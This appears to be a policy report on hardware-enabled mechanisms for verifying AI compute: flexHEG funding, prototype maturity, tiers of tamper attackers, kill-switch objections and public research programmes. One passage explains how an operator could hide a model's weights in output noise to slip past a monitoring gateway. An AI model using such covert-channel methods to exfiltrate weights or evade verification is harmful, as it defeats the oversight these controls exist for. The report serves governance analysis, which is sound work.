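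Private donors paid for much of the early work. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), three funders expected to give $4.1 million in a grant round devoted entirely to flexHEG. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to provide $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

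The round included recommended grants of $1.34 million for two projects at a company called Earendil, one on security layers and one on standards. It also included $1.23 million for Amodo Design and $461,000 for TamperSec, the enclosure company. Most of the rest was for university groups in the United States. All the grants were for general support, so the amounts do not show how much the recipients spent on enclosures.

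The whole round came to less than half of Petrie and Aarne's lower estimate of $10 million. In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy announced plans to distribute another $2–10 million and named secure enclosures and red-teaming, in which testers attack a design to find its weaknesses, among the work it wanted to fund. If the funders paid out everything they planned, the two rounds would total $6–14 million. That might be enough to start the roadmap, but it is far below the upper estimate.

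By April 2025 there was one flexHEG prototype, which Petrie and Aarne describe briefly. It measures an accelerator's power use in detail from the outside. Power readings are hard to falsify without altering the hardware, and they can help show what kind of work a chip is doing. The prototype tests a way for a guarantee processor to gather evidence, but not a secure enclosure.

A year later, Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG architecture or tested it against physical attacks. Ansari classed it as "requires R&D", which corresponds to technology readiness levels 2–3. The flexHEG memo had aimed for level 7 or above by December 2025. The full system was therefore not ready by then, although some components were already at level 6 when the memo appeared. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, so a company or an intelligence agency may have made more progress in secret.

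The alternatives that could be added to existing data centers were also at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* expresses the hope that critics will improve the design on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. Cankaya and colleagues call their network gateway conceptual, though every component is either already in use or reconfigured commercial hardware. Customers will not receive even samples of the nearest commercial product, AMD's tamper-resistant Versal line, until the second half of 2027.

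### Is it too early to rely on this technology?

Ansari's main criticism is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. Governments can already inspect buildings, meter electricity and require cloud companies to report large customers, but they cannot yet buy a chip that proves to a rival what it computed. Ansari quotes an earlier paper by Sastry and colleagues that called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", and advises governments to fund the research before passing laws that depend on it, because a mandate that nobody can enforce would damage the regulator's credibility.

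Supporters mostly accept this description but draw a different conclusion from it. After an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, ten authors wrote up its conclusions in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They include Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp, James Petrie and Vincent Immler, whose team built the PUF covers. O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware takes so long to reach the market that researchers cannot wait until a government needs it. They want governments and developers to have tools available that they can later choose to use or ignore. CNAS made a similar argument for the chips themselves, suggesting that manufacturers install the security features early even if nobody uses them at first.

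This is a good argument for research and prototypes, and for a dormant firmware feature, which costs little until someone turns it on. It is weaker for a self-disabling enclosure, because false alarms would cost the owner money years before any treaty existed. A tamper-evident enclosure is much cheaper to install in advance.

O'Gara and colleagues list open challenges that include protection against well-resourced attackers, privacy for chip owners, compatibility with many chip and network designs, cost, disruption to operations and the time needed for large-scale deployment. Petrie and Aarne name ease of integration with current hardware as their main uncertainty and suggest two studies to reduce it. One would measure how often accelerators really need maintenance and how far operators could reduce that need. The other would record the exact timing of accelerator instructions and memory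 changes to find out whether a guarantee processor could check them as planned.

### The missing test against a state

In the abstract of *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, Petrie and colleagues promised mechanisms that would withstand tampering even by states. By 2025, Petrie and Aarne were no longer confident of this, and no public test has settled the question since.

Ansari replies that critics and supporters are both using the wrong standard. Asking whether a device is "tamper-proof" treats every attacker alike, so Ansari separates three kinds:

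| Attacker | Likely approach | What the hardware should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding fees or reporting rules | Weak firmware checks and disguised workloads | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| A well-funded group in a permissive country | Selected physical attacks with commercially available tools | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| A state with specialised chip laboratories | Altering individual chips, or a backdoor inserted during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

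On this view, a state's ability to open one enclosure proves little unless it can do the same to thousands.

Ansari lists hardware off-switches among the core mechanisms for a treaty. If a state can defeat the off-switches on its own chips, they can no longer shut those chips down, even if the tampering leaves clear evidence. Such evidence does not restrain a state that has openly left the agreement.

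Evidence about the enclosure also cannot show whether a chip contained a backdoor before a factory sealed it, and nobody can patch such a flaw after the chips are installed. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and three co-authors concluded that no single technique for checking chip design and manufacture gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary.

Cankaya and colleagues' gateway avoids this problem, but an owner could still send data through it by hiding the data in the slight run-to-run variation of AI models' outputs, at a rate of perhaps tens of megabits a second for a busy cluster. Even at 10 megabits a second (about 108 gigabytes a day), the owner could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in just over nine days. The gateway also depends on guards or other physical monitoring to ensure that no hidden connection leaves the building.

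### Dependence on chipmakers

Outsiders can design an enclosure, but they cannot easily put one into a commercial accelerator, because building flexHEG into the chip or its circuit board requires the manufacturer's help and access to its trade secrets. Secure boot also prevents outsiders from changing the firmware. Petrie and Aarne report that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, at least one of which has full access to the GPU's memory controllers. NVIDIA could probably reprogram some of these processors to check rules, but nobody else could without its cooperation.

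As an alternative, Petrie and Aarne propose using parts that matter less to performance. Some servers have a plug-in management module that operators can replace without changing the motherboard. It already has access to information such as power use, so a flexHEG version might cause little disruption. However, the module is not on the accelerator's main data path, and an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. Designers who expect little help from manufacturers may have to accept weaker security.

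O'Gara and colleagues think manufacturers might have reasons to help. A company that could show where its chips were might be able to sell them in more countries. It could also enforce its terms of service. NVIDIA's terms, for example, forbid connecting large numbers of its cheaper gaming GPUs to train AI models, but some customers have done so. Intel On Demand, which keeps some features of a processor locked until the customer pays for them, is a commercial precedent, and Ansari notes that RAND compared licensed GPUs to it.

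But Intel makes money from its lock, while a treaty enclosure would mostly add costs. Better access to export markets is a stronger incentive, though O'Gara and colleagues concede that governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before relaxing existing export controls. They think the technology is more likely to discourage governments from extending the controls to more countries.

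### The fear of a kill switch

A country that imports its accelerators may worry more about who controls the protection than about whether it works. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement. A few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would gain power over computers that other countries depend on. Governments could also abuse similar powers at home, for example to protect large AI companies from competition or to suppress independent research.

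CNAS replies that on-chip governance needs neither secret surveillance nor insecure back doors. That is true of verification, in which an owner chooses to prove something about a chip's work, but it is less reassuring about operating licences. If a foreign regulator can stop a country's accelerators by refusing to renew their licences, that country has good reason to call the arrangement a kill switch.

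The flexHEG designers answer the political objection by proposing to divide the authority among several governments, but this relies on technology even less mature than the enclosure. Ansari supports the division in principle but gives multiparty control of training runs the lowest feasibility rating, "speculative". No prototype exists, and designers have yet to settle who would manage the keys, what would happen if one government failed to respond, and how much delay the approvals would add.

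The objection is much weaker against a tamper-evident enclosure, which cannot turn anything off. Some risk of abuse remains, because inspectors need a register of chips and their owners. Ansari cites a warning from Sastry and colleagues that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse such registers. O'Gara and colleagues also want limits on what outsiders may learn from the hardware and how they may use that information.

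### Is the window closing?

Governments can influence the design of AI chips because so few companies make them. Ansari argues that this influence may not last. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability, and new training methods let distant groups of chips work together over ordinary internet connections. Startups had already used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents.

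Ansari puts the end of the window at about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. A programme that started in December 2026 and took 5.5 to 8 years would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034, which is too late in the pessimistic scenario but in time in the optimistic one. The scenarios are uncertain. Ansari cites one assessment that China is years or even decades from self-sufficiency in advanced chips, and another that its domestic chips are approaching recent Western designs.

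In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more optimistic about controlling production. They point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make all high-bandwidth memory, and ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for the next few years.

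They expect efforts to find existing chips to be the first to fail. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that owned them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large, visible sites, so a government could find more, but satellite images may not reveal data centers that use less than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The 2,048-chip cluster that trained DeepSeek V3 would use far less power than that.

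Even if chip production stays concentrated until 2036, delay would increase the number of accelerators sold without protection, which inspectors may later have to find and enclose. Older chips may be too slow to compete at the frontier, but a rule on smaller training runs would still have to cover them.

The spread of chipmaking also affects some designs more than others. Export licensing becomes less effective when buyers can get chips elsewhere. Under a treaty, each state would agree to enclose its own accelerators, and a rack enclosure could in principle hold both Chinese and American chips. The states would still need a reliable count of each other's chips, which becomes harder to get as more factories produce them.

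Koopmanschap and Barten think governments can act without waiting for better hardware. They would move all AI accelerators into monitored buildings and combine inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and whatever on-chip mechanisms exist. If inspectors still had doubts, the operator could cut the power to the whole site. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending attestation to an entire data center and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access. These plans could start sooner than a programme to redesign accelerators, but they require much more access to the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and do not address objections about sovereignty, law and commerce.

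### Public research and legal requirements

Two American think tanks have proposed public programmes to speed up the work. CNAS wanted the president to order the creation of a working group led by NIST, with staff from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department would promise chip companies better access to export markets if they added specified security features, instead of paying them for research. It might, for example, agree not to extend export controls to new countries, or make it easier for them to sell to lower-risk customers in China.

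CNAS also proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips. The prize would have been a cheap way to begin the missing tests because it required no new hardware. As the features improved, the government would allow exports to progressively riskier destinations.

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), recommends a publicly backed open research programme. The programme could follow the model of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, or take the form of a Focused Research Organization, a temporary body set up to solve one technical problem. IFP presents hardware-based verification as a way to export AI chips more widely, protect intellectual property and prove that nobody has sabotaged a customer's computations.

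CNAS's plan would give manufacturers a direct reason to put the results into their products. Its main incentive costs the government little, but works only while export controls keep companies out of markets they want. IFP's open programme seems better suited to treaties, because a rival state is unlikely to trust an enclosure whose design it cannot examine. The programme would still need a manufacturer willing to use the design. Combining open research with export incentives for adoption would address more of the problem than either plan alone.

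Governments have funded related work on a small scale. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency paid for the 2025 flexHEG reports. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) describes a $4.8 million project to develop a secure GPU prototype, a larger budget than the whole 2024 flexHEG grant round. A team including Northrop Grumman leads the project, which uses mature commercial technology and proven protection methods. But the prototype is for military equipment near the front line, where the owner wants the protection because an enemy might capture the device.

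The European Union has offered money for tamper-resistant chips as part of its general cybersecurity research. According to Ísland.is' *Applications open for Horizon Europe cybersecurity grants*, projects could receive €3–4 million each, and applications closed on 15 September 2026. The topics include defences against hardware backdoors and better tracing of components during manufacture. Both would be useful for flexHEG, although the call is not specifically about AI governance.

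Legal requirements for secure enclosures are further away. Ansari examined the EU's AI Act, the 2023 American executive order and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and found that all three relied on companies to report their own computing figures. None established an independent technical way to check those figures or required accelerators to be put in secure enclosures. The United States revoked its order in January 2025.
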